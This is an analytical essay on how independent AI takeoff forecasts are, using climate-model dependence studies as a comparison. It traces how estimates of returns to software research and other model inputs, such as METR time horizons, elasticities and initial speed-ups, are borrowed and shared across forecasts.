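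Asking which further model would make agreement count for more is more useful than asking whether agreement counts. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope and saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. One explanation was that the particles were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen could not have ruled this out, so Brown tried powdered glass and rock, and these jiggled too.

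Brown's trials were far from independent, because he used the same sort of equipment throughout and a vibrating table would have misled him every time. Yet seeing powdered glass move was still strong evidence against the idea that the particles were alive. Such cases help explain why Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that definitions of diversity based on independence miss the kind that matters in robustness analysis.

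The two approaches fit together better than this suggests, because ruling out a rival explanation changes the likelihood ratio. In the bridge example, you might read one newspaper and put 50% on a real collapse, 30% on a reporter who misheard an official at a press conference, and 20% on an official who was wrong. A second copy of the paper fits all three explanations equally well, so you stay at 50%. A rival newspaper then prints the same story after sending its own reporter to the press conference. If the second reporter had only a 10% chance of mishearing the official in the same way as the first, your confidence in the collapse rises to 68%.

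A third newspaper with a reporter in the same room raises your confidence only from 68% to 71%, because the remaining doubt is mostly about the official. Suppose the third newspaper instead sends a photographer to the river, and a picture of a collapsed bridge has only a 10% chance of appearing if the bridge is standing. Publishing that picture would raise your confidence from 68% to 96%, even though the number of newspapers in agreement is the same.

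### How climate scientists measure dependence

Climate scientists have tried to measure overlap between models directly. Their main collection comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which accepts simulations from any research centre willing to take part. Nobody designed the collection to be diverse, and the centres share literature, methods and sometimes code.

Treating these models as independent estimates scattered around the truth gives an absurdly narrow range for climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves calculate that, for 19 models from the project's third round, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. Researchers could make it as narrow as they liked by building more models, without learning anything more about the climate.

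#### Family trees

In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti drew up a family tree of climate models. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, Masson and Knutti compared how surface temperature and rainfall varied over space and time in each model's control run, a simulation without changes such as rising greenhouse gases. They grouped the most similar models together, then the most similar groups, and so on. Models with shared components ended up close together on the tree.

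Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that the next generation of climate models matched observations better but remained strongly tied to its predecessors. A new version of a model therefore doesn't count as independent evidence. Kuma and colleagues later traced the ancestry of the models' code and grouped 167 models into 12 main families, as summarized in Eos.

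#### Counting effective models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to estimate how many independent models a group of related models amounts to, which a family tree doesn't show. They compared 24 models' simulations of 1979–1999 with observations for 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind. This gave a map of errors for each model and quantity, showing, for example, where a model was too wet or too dry. They then checked how similar different models' maps were.

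The maps were very similar. The average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Pennell and Reichler subtracted the error pattern the models shared to see how much similarity remained. Even then, they estimated the effective number of models at only about 7.5 with one statistical method and 9 with another. One more model would have added 1% to 1.5% to the total information, compared with about 4% for an independent model.

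With the common errors included, the first of these methods gave an effective number of three to four. This figure is more relevant to whether a consensus is right, because a consensus can't reveal errors that all the models share.

Even three to four may be too high, because the method squares each correlation before adding them up. With equal correlations, it gives n/(1+(n−1)ρ²) instead of n/(1+(n−1)ρ). For 24 models with a correlation of 0.4, that is 5.1 instead of 2.4. The method measures the number of distinct patterns of error, whereas the earlier formula measures how precise the average is. Two studies can therefore report different "effective numbers" for the same models without either being wrong.

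Annan and Hargreaves object to the higher figures. If the collection contained eight independent models, each as likely to be too high as too low, all eight would be too high or all eight too low only once in 128 times. The models' full range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the truth with 99% probability. They find this implausible, given the limitations that all climate models share. Their objection is a good one, because any independence that remains after you subtract the common error is independence around the consensus, which may itself be wrong.

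#### Copies and shared assumptions

One way to handle overlap is to remove the near-copies. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend a similar general rule, which is to take one model from each institution, drop any that are copies of another institution's model, and keep extra ones that take a clearly different approach. They report that this worked about as well as more elaborate methods for the project's fifth round.

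Models from the same institution resemble one another. Annan and Hargreaves tested this by imagining a researcher who knows one model's results and must pick out, from the unlabelled results of 24 others, the model from the same institution. Guessing blindly gives the right answer a probability of 0.04. Favouring the results most like the known model's raised this to 0.09, averaged over nine pairs of models from the same institution.

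Near-copies account for only a small part of the overlap among climate models. When Pennell and Reichler removed one model from each of six closely related pairs, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was shared across the whole collection, including models from centres with no obvious connection. Counting one model per institution removes double counting but leaves the field's common assumptions in place. The same would be true of counting one takeoff model per organization.

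Models can produce similar results without shared origins. One of the closest matches in Annan and Hargreaves's temperature data was between a French and an American model with no particular connection. Annan and Hargreaves would not give either model less weight, since the two teams may have reached similar results because both were right.

#### What takeoff models lack

To tell shared accuracy from shared error, researchers need observations to compare the models against. Climate scientists have decades of measurements from all over the world, but even their results can be hard to interpret. Abramowitz and colleagues explain that, for some quantities, the errors of two perfectly independent models should have a correlation of 0.5. This is because both models' errors are measured against the same natural fluctuations in the real climate, which are partly chance. If these fluctuations are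 as large as those in each model, they account for half of the variance in each model's error.

No AI takeoff has happened, so no takeoff model has a known error, and nobody can calculate ρ from data. Even after one takeoff, each model would have only one known error, or a handful, which wouldn't be enough to calculate it. Researchers could use family trees and guessing games now, because these methods need only the models' results and origins. But they can't distinguish models that agree because they are right from models that repeat the same mistake.

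Another option is to test takeoff models on past events, such as the recent pace of AI progress, but climate research gives some reason for caution. Abramowitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers treated one model's simulation as the real world and used its "past" to choose among the other models. Choosing those with the most accurate average temperatures for 1956–2013 improved predictions for the rest of the century, but choosing those with the most accurate *trends* did not. A model can match the past for reasons that don't carry over to the future, and a takeoff may differ more from ordinary AI progress than one century's climate differs from the next's.

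The remaining option is to trace what the models have in common. Julien Boé did this for climate models in 2018 by counting how many major components, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, each pair shared. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike. He had to use version numbers to decide which components were identical, because many centres don't publish their code. Takeoff models are much smaller, so it is possible to check where each input came from.

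## Where the estimates of returns to research come from

The first input to trace is r, the returns to research effort, because it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research. Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so every published value of r is based on data about human researchers. Few fields have usable data, and many of the values in takeoff models originate in a single study of five kinds of software.

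### Dividing one growth rate by another

The method comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast research effort grew with how fast its results grew, in the whole US economy and in fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development. They measured effort as spending on research divided by researchers' wages. Their estimate of r is the growth rate of the results divided by that of the effort. If a field's technology improves by 6% a year while its research effort grows by 3%, r is 2.

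Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an estimate of r of about 0.32 for the whole economy. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25%. Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. For computer hardware, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson of about 7, though they warn that it may be somewhat too high. Because r varies so much between fields, an estimate for AI software has to come from data on software.

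The economists also had trouble matching a field's results to the research behind them, a problem that affects every later study. For this reason, they left out most of the fields they examined. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower the price of light, for example, and the economists didn't know how to add up all the research that contributed.

### Five kinds of software

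Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the economists' equation to software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much stronger each improvement makes it. The researchers converted each gain in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, which gave them a detailed history of the program's efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

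The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that r is above 1. But the number of tests is an odd measure of labour, because each test uses computer time as well as a developer's attention. If the number of tests grew faster than the human effort behind them, r for labour alone is higher than 0.83.

The other four fields have no such history. They are computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), and SAT solvers (which check whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once). For each field, the researchers had one number for progress, the average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant work. They started with a wide range of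 plausible values for r and updated it on this one data point. The central estimates of r were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers.

All four estimates are above 1, but none is reliably above 1. For vision, the middle 90% of the range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI points out that nobody can test whether the equation fits with a single data point.

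A simplified version of the vision estimate shows how weak its support is. Efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 corresponds to the number of authors doubling about every 12.6 months. But the nine-month figure is itself an estimate, for which Tadepalli reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. If the growth in authors is held fixed, that interval alone allows any r between 0.5 and 3.2.

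More data wouldn't necessarily solve this. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any measure of research effort: the equation should fit the record of progress better with the measure than with λ set to zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference to progress. They report that often none of the measures they try meets this standard. Researchers may still contribute to progress, but the records are too short or too noisy to show what they contribute, which is what r describes.

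Researchers also differ on which of the five results to trust most. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because it has the best data, and concludes that the evidence for an explosion driven by software alone isn't strong. Eth and Davidson give more weight to vision because it has more in common with the most advanced AI. Both reasons are sensible, but favoring chess leads to a starting value of 0.83, while favoring vision leads to 1.4.

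### From five estimates to a model's input

Eth and Davidson used all five of these values and added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

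Eth and Davidson then allowed for two kinds of progress that the efficiency figures miss, each of which might double r. One is improvement made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. The other is AI that can do new things, rather than the same things more efficiently. Their best guess became 1 to 4, the range that Tadepalli lists when he compares published estimates. But that range still applies to a world in which researchers get more compute every year. They lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for constant compute, the condition assumed in a software intelligence explosion. A value of 1 is in the middle of that range, at twice the lower end and half the upper end.

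Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they, like Eth and Davidson, draw heavily on Epoch's estimates. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements add to progress | × 1.45 | 4 |
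| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers stop getting larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The doubling in the first step is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in computer vision. The cut from 4 to 3 is a judgement with no supporting calculation. The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software improves by ten more orders of magnitude, and that three of those ten will be reached by 2030.

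The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments alone would give 4, and the downward ones alone would give 0.4. Davidson and Houlden divide and multiply 1.2 by three to get a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6. That is about as wide as the gap between 0.4 and 4, which seems right for a number that depends so much on judgement.

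Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, and Parker Whitfill published new estimates in 2025. They used the same general method, with publications standing in for research effort, and added language models. Their central estimate of r was 1.26 for vision, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For reinforcement learning, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1, and language models are the kind of AI that matters most here. Eth and Davidson had already mentioned preliminary analysis at Epoch that put r for language models at least as high as for vision, so that analysis and the published estimate may well be the same work. Ho and Whitfill concluded that the debate needed experiments, and put this in their title.

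Chan and colleagues averaged the three estimates and put them straight into the equation, without Davidson and Houlden's adjustments.

Tadepalli took a different route. For effort, he used the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.4. For progress, he combined four measurements of how fast AI becomes more efficient, which gave 0.92 on the same scale. Dividing the two gives an r of 1.07. The four measurements disagree so much that it's worth doing the division separately for each:

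- the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test gives 1.36;
- the compute needed to train language models gives 1.15;
- the compute needed to train vision models gives 1.07;
- the part of the progress in language models that doesn't depend on using more compute gives 0.10.

His estimate is the most independent of the group, because it doesn't count authors and relies mainly on the cost of running AI. But the second and third measurements come from Epoch's researchers, and Ho and Whitfill supplied one of his two figures for staff growth. The periods also differ. The staff figures mostly cover the time since late 2022, while the language-model training data end in 2023.

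The AI Futures Project's forecasts fit this family less well. Davidson and Houlden note that *AI 2027* relied less on estimates of r than their own paper does, and acceleration in the project's newer model doesn't depend on a single r.

The table below shows how the estimates are related. Most of the ranges cover 90% or 95% of the probability, but those from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden are judgements.

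| r | Field and data | Source | Kind of estimate | Use in takeoff models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.32 | US productivity and research effort | Bloom and others | New data | None directly |
| 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Chess program; number of tests | Erdil and colleagues | New data | None directly |
| 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Vision; author counts | Erdil and colleagues | New estimate from existing efficiency data | Starting value for Davidson and Houlden |
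| 1.1, 1.6 and 3.5 | Linear programming, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers; author counts | Erdil and colleagues | New estimates from existing efficiency data | None directly |
| 1–4, or 0.5–2 with constant compute | The five software values above, plus algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | Adjustment by judgement | Background to Davidson and Houlden |
| 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | The 1.4 for vision | Davidson and Houlden | Adjustment by judgement | Their own simulation |
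| 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Vision; publications | Ho and Whitfill | Reanalysis | Chan and colleagues |
| 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Language models; publications | Ho and Whitfill | New field, same method | Chan and colleagues |
| 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Four measures of efficiency; company staff | Tadepalli | New combination of existing data | His own simulation |

Three calculations use r: Davidson and Houlden's, Chan and colleagues', and Tadepalli's. All of them use progress in computer vision as an input, and none uses the chess estimate, which has the most detailed data of any software estimate and the only central value below 1.

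### Errors the estimates share

An estimate of r can be wrong because effort or progress is measured badly, or because something else grew at the same time. The studies use similar measures, so their errors tend to be correlated.

An author count can miss some researchers without biasing the estimate of r, as long as the missing ones grow in number as fast as the rest, because only the growth rate enters the calculation. Erdil and colleagues use chess to illustrate what happens when the growth rates differ. One could count the people working on the best chess programs or everyone working on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If progress depends on the wider group, the narrow count overstates the growth in effort and makes r too low. For example, if the narrow count doubles every year and the wider one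 every two years, switching to the wider count doubles r.

Author counts can also mismeasure the growth in research effort when the mix of authors changes. If a boom brings in many people who contribute less than their predecessors, the count overstates that growth, and the estimate of r is again too low. The estimate is too high if a growing share of the important work happens inside companies that don't publish it, because the count misses that work. Chan and colleagues conclude that the error could go either way, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

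The second shared error is in how the estimates measure efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how much compute it takes to *run* AI, which sets the size of the AI workforce. Most of the estimates instead measure how much compute it takes to *train* AI, because that is what the data cover. For reinforcement learning, the data measure how much practice a system needs, which is an even worse proxy for the compute needed to run it.

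The limited evidence suggests that using training efficiency in place of running efficiency makes r slightly too low. OpenAI found that the efficiency of running image-recognition systems doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Their training efficiency doubled every 16 months over a slightly longer period. For language models, the figures in Tadepalli's pool imply that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for running and 8.4 months for training. The 7-month figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, and its uncertainty is much larger than the gap between the two figures.

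Growing compute is a more serious problem. Over the years these studies cover, researchers had more and more compute for experiments. Dividing progress by the growth in labour alone credits researchers with progress that the extra compute made possible. In a software intelligence explosion compute stops growing, so this error makes the estimates of r too high.

Comparing two measurements of progress in vision gives some idea of how much too high the estimates are. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which tracked a single fixed level of ability, found a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden treat OpenAI's figure as closer to what researchers could achieve on hardware of a fixed size. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the estimate for vision from 1.4 to 0.8.

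For the other comparison, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much compute the model uses. Only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, which is why the last item in Tadepalli's list is 0.10.

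That 0.10 is probably too pessimistic a value for r. An explosion would start with an enormous stock of hardware, and researchers might still find improvements that work at that scale. But the result shows that much of what the other studies count as software progress may have needed growing hardware. If so, every estimate of r based on training efficiency would be too high, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error.

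Other omissions make r too low. Most estimates cover only a model's main training and leave out later improvements. According to Eth and Davidson, one such improvement often helps a model in a particular area as much as training it with five times the compute. The estimates also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case making AI smarter would add more to research than the equation allows.

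It is unclear whether these errors make the estimates of r too high or too low overall. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments lower r slightly, while Eth and Davidson's raise it and then halve it to account for constant compute. Readers who think hardware drove most of the recent progress will want to lower r much further, while those who think smarter AI will matter more than additional AI will want to raise it.

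### What one number does to a takeoff

The calculation by Chan and colleagues is simple enough to rerun with other values of r. With their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. For the pace to rise tenfold, quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before, so the nine take

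4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

These values of λ and β give an r of 1.39. Lowering r to 0.83, the value for chess, while keeping β at 1.01 means lowering λ to 0.84. Each doubling then takes about 13% *longer* than the one before, and the same nine doublings take about 68 months. By the end, progress has slowed to about a third of its original pace.

The next table repeats the exercise for other central estimates, with β at 1.01 throughout. In every row, software ends up about 500 times better than it started.

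| r | Where the value comes from | Nine doublings, in months | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.89 | Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 10 | 270 times as fast |
| 1.39 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 17 | 11 times as fast |
| 1.26 | Vision, Ho and Whitfill | 22 | 5 times as fast |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 34 | 1.6 times as fast |
| 1.00 | The threshold | 41 | Unchanged |
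| 0.83 | Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 68 | A third as fast |

The top row is hard to believe because it requires a λ of 1.9, which means that doubling the number of researchers would nearly quadruple the speed of progress. Even the 1.40 in the original calculation conflicts with Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's review of earlier studies. According to Erdil and colleagues, the review found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which means a λ well below 1.

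The data behind these estimates can't determine λ and β separately, because when progress and effort both grow steadily, their growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. The length of the takeoff depends on the difference between them, so setting λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens the nine doublings from 17 months to 21. A tenfold speed-up then needs twelve doublings, which take 23 months. The length also depends on which exponent changes when r does. If r falls to 0.83 because β rises while λ stays at 1.40, the nine doublings take 102 months, compared with 68 if λ falls and β stays fixed.

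The same substitution affects the other models too. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r starts above 1 in 58% of draws. Centring their range on 0.83 instead of 1.2, with the same width, reduces this to 42%. In Tadepalli's simulation, an explosion requires returns from efficiency above 1, which occur in 56% of draws. Moving their median to 0.83 with the same relative spread would reduce that to about 34%.

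## The other inputs: borrowed measurements and authors' guesses

Besides the returns to research effort, a takeoff model needs a starting speed, an estimate of how much that speed rises when AI takes over the research, and a point at which improvement runs out. Modelers rarely measure these themselves, so they borrow published numbers where they exist and guess the rest.

### The speed of software progress

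Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, and Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months. Tadepalli's central estimate works out to about 9 months. If the first doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole takeoff. Chan and colleagues' 17-month takeoff would take 11 months if the first doubling took 3 months, and 34 months if it took 9.

These figures are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. They shortened this to 6 months to include improvements made after a model's main training, which Epoch's figure leaves out. They then shortened it to 3 months because they measure software by how much research it can do, and more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They used the same reasoning to double their estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8. If they overestimated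 the gain in capability, their simulated progress both starts too fast and is too likely to accelerate.

Tadepalli's figure also relies partly on work by Epoch's researchers. It is three times Davidson and Houlden's, mostly because he doesn't make their adjustments.

### Tadepalli's six inputs

Tadepalli lists a source for every input, so his paper is a good one to trace. In his model, an explosion happens only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough and the share of research tasks AI can do grows fast enough. He needs six numbers to check both conditions. The growth rates below are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

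| Input | Central value (range) | Source | Uncertainty it explains alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 (0.42–2.02) | Four published estimates, pooled | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 (0.64–1.15) | OpenAI staff counts from Ho and Whitfill; company headcounts from Epoch AI | 11% |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 1.93 (1.57–2.36) | METR | 0% |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 (0.31–0.71) | Borrowed estimates of progress in algorithms and compute | 1% |
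| How quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 (0.52–1.87) | His own fit to METR's tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 (0–0.83) | Epoch AI's GATE model | 2% |

He estimated only one of the six himself, and he used METR's data to do it.

The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear, on average, if we learned that input exactly. Learning the growth in efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on combinations of inputs, such as whether efficiency grows faster than staff. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

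This kind of analysis depends on the ranges the modeler chose, so an input can look unimportant because its range is too narrow. Tadepalli, for example, reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by about 23% a year, far below his range, which starts at 90%. Using the 23% figure would raise his estimate of returns from efficiency from about 1.1 to more than 4, well above the threshold.

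### Four estimates of efficiency

Published estimates disagree most about the most important input. The four estimates that Tadepalli pools range from a 9% improvement per year to a 3.2-fold improvement per year. On a logarithmic scale, the highest is 13 times the lowest.

Even the highest estimate, which comes closest to what the model requires, is indirect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the falling price of running publicly downloadable models that reach a fixed score on a science test. They removed the part of the fall they attributed to better hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, so the estimate depends heavily on which prices one picks and what one removes.

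Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth. He sets the width of his range by averaging the uncertainties of the individual estimates, which ignores how much the estimates differ. As a result, his simulation almost never draws a value as low as 9% a year, although that is one of his four starting estimates.

The omission makes little difference to his result. If the computer instead picked one of the four sources for each draw, in proportion to its weight, and then drew from that source's range, returns from efficiency would exceed 1 in about 57% of draws, compared with 56% in the paper. The weights matter much more. Giving the lowest estimate half the weight would reduce the 57% to about 34%, and how much weight it deserves is a matter of judgement.

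### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's *time horizon*. Time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster rate because it covers the years in which people have used AI for research.

He then converts time horizons into a share of AI research. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that the amount of work declines regularly as tasks get longer. With his fitted value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. Three doublings, or about 13 months at METR's rate, would leave humans less than 7% of the work they had at the start.

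That fit uses the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he includes all 27 tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work instead. The longest task with a measured time took 18.5 hours, so any estimate for research projects that take weeks is an extrapolation.

Tadepalli draws his inputs independently because they come from "unrelated data sources". But both the growth in time horizons and the spread of task lengths come from METR's tasks. METR says its tasks differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. If AI research is messier than these tasks, both inputs could be wrong for the same reason.

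This overlap hardly matters within his simulation. Even if the two inputs always rose and fell together, the spread of their product would grow by only about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and efficiency is usually the tighter constraint. The overlap matters more when we compare models. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the length of coding tasks to estimate when its automated coder will arrive. If METR's tasks make AI look more useful for research than it is, both forecasts will be too optimistic about automation.

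### Elasticities from the wider economy

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Tadepalli needs the elasticity between different research tasks, which determines how much the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. He says no estimate of it exists.

He therefore uses GATE's value of 0.61. Davidson's 2023 model uses 0.67, and a model of AI-driven growth by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh uses 0.5. All three values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. None of those estimates comes from observing AI research, so the closeness of the three values doesn't show agreement about AI research.

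Small differences in this number can have large effects. Suppose AI does 90% of the research tasks and has unlimited compute, while the original human researchers do the remaining 10%. In Tadepalli's equations, research output can then rise at most:

- 10-fold with an elasticity of 0;
- 100-fold at 0.5;
- about 370-fold at 0.61;
- about 1,100-fold at 0.67;
- about 760,000-fold at 0.83, the top of GATE's range.

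In his simulation the elasticity explains only 2% of the uncertainty, because efficiency usually limits progress before these ceilings do. A model in which human work is the main bottleneck would depend much more on the elasticity.

The closest evidence from AI itself is about a different pair of inputs, research labour and the compute used for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which suggests that labour replaces compute easily. When they counted only experiments as large as the biggest training runs, they found an elasticity of about zero, which suggests that labour can't replace compute at all. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of exactly 1.

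### The initial speed-up

For some inputs, such as how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, modelers can borrow only other people's opinions. Davidson and Houlden compare six ways of estimating this speed-up for their starting point of 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress | Whose judgement |
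| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask researchers for the total | 10 | Five AI researchers |
| Ask about each source of improvement separately | 28 | The same five researchers |
| Ask how much having less compute would slow researchers down | 21 | Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, plus that team's assumptions |
| Add up specific gains, such as fewer wasted experiments | 5 for a superhuman coder; 417 for a superhuman researcher | The *AI 2027* team |
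| Imagine a company with fewer and slower researchers | Large, but no figure | Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland |
| Put the extra labour into the growth equation | 15 | Davidson and Houlden |

Half of these methods involve the *AI 2027* team, counting Lifland, so it is hard to treat the two forecasts as separate opinions about how fast takeoff would start. The two survey figures in the first rows come from the same five people. The last method uses the model's own equation, in which thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast and thirty times the thinking speed makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a total of about 15. But the 2.8 depends on how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on that.

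They set the median of their 2 to 32 range at 8, below most of the figures in the table, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements before full automation. That is a sensible reason for a lower median, but it doesn't determine whether the median should be 8, 4 or 12.

The choice has a large effect on their headline results. Fitting three years of AI progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress. If software kept its starting pace for a year, an initial speed-up of 6 or more would be enough, and 60% of their draws are above 6. Their full simulation gives 57%. Fitting ten years into one would require a speed-up of 20, which 17% of draws exceed, and the full simulation gives 18%.

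The match is partly luck, because some runs accelerate after the start and others slow down. Still, you could nearly reproduce both percentages from this one guess, without using r.

### The distance to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden use two steps to estimate that the limits of software lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI that can automate the research.

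The first step compares AI training with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They suppose that training the AI takes 10^28, four orders of magnitude more, and widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

The second step asks how much better than human learning a learning system could be:

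- much more training data than one lifetime provides (10 to 100,000 times better);
- a larger share of relevant data (3 to 10);
- better teaching material (3 to 300);
- freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3 to 100);
- going beyond the ablest humans by combining the traits that make people differ (3 to 10);
- a better learning algorithm (3 to 30);
- closer coordination between copies (3 to 10).

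Multiplying the low figures gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden reduced this upper figure to ten because fourteen seemed extremely high and some of the items might overlap. Adding the two steps gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Only the first item on the list comes from a detailed calculation, which assumes that a rule for training language models also applies to brains. Davidson got the rest largely by asking people how AI could improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, then having others review the answers. He has described the item for better learning algorithms as essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements, which he added after a reviewer suggested there could be more. The argument doesn't rule out a gain of 300 or 3,000 instead of 30.

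The top of the range, ten orders of magnitude, also didn't match the total of the high figures. An earlier version of the paper gave that total as twelve. When a reader pointed out that it was fourteen, Davidson corrected the total but kept ten as the top of the range. He also tried sixteen, which barely changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one but raised the chance of fitting ten years into one by roughly ten percentage points. The guess about limits therefore matters mainly for the most extreme takeoffs.

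### How a guess spreads

When a modeler borrows a measurement, the citation usually shows where it came from. Guesses also spread through conversation and comments on drafts, which are much harder to trace.

Suppose one forecaster thinks the initial speed-up will be 4 and another thinks it will be 16. After discussing their estimates, each moves a quarter of the way towards the other on a logarithmic scale, and they publish 5.7 and 11.3. The gap between them has shrunk from a factor of four to a factor of two, but the midpoint on that scale is still 8 and is no more likely to be right. It was reasonable for them to listen to each other, but a reader who sees only the published figures will think the evidence is more consistent than it is.

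It's worse if both forecasters got their sense of a reasonable number from the same third person, because that person's error then shifts the midpoint too. This can happen even if none of them share any data.

Davidson and Houlden's paper shows how easily this could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project helped with the diagram for the calculation about the brain's training data, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 study of returns to research, wrote code for it. Greenblatt, whose estimates the paper uses to translate effective compute into ability, reviewed the draft. He also spent about three hours reviewing GATE and compared it with Davidson's and Kokotajlo's models. Reviews like these catch mistakes and may not have changed any inputs, but a reviewer brings the same sense of what is plausible to each draft.

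### How inputs drove Davidson's 2023 results

The headline date in Davidson's earlier model depends on inputs that few readers look at. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gives five arguments for later dates than the model's. One concerns the parallelization penalty, which corresponds to λ in the growth equation. Changing it from 0.7 to 0.1, with the other inputs at Davidson's best guesses, moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

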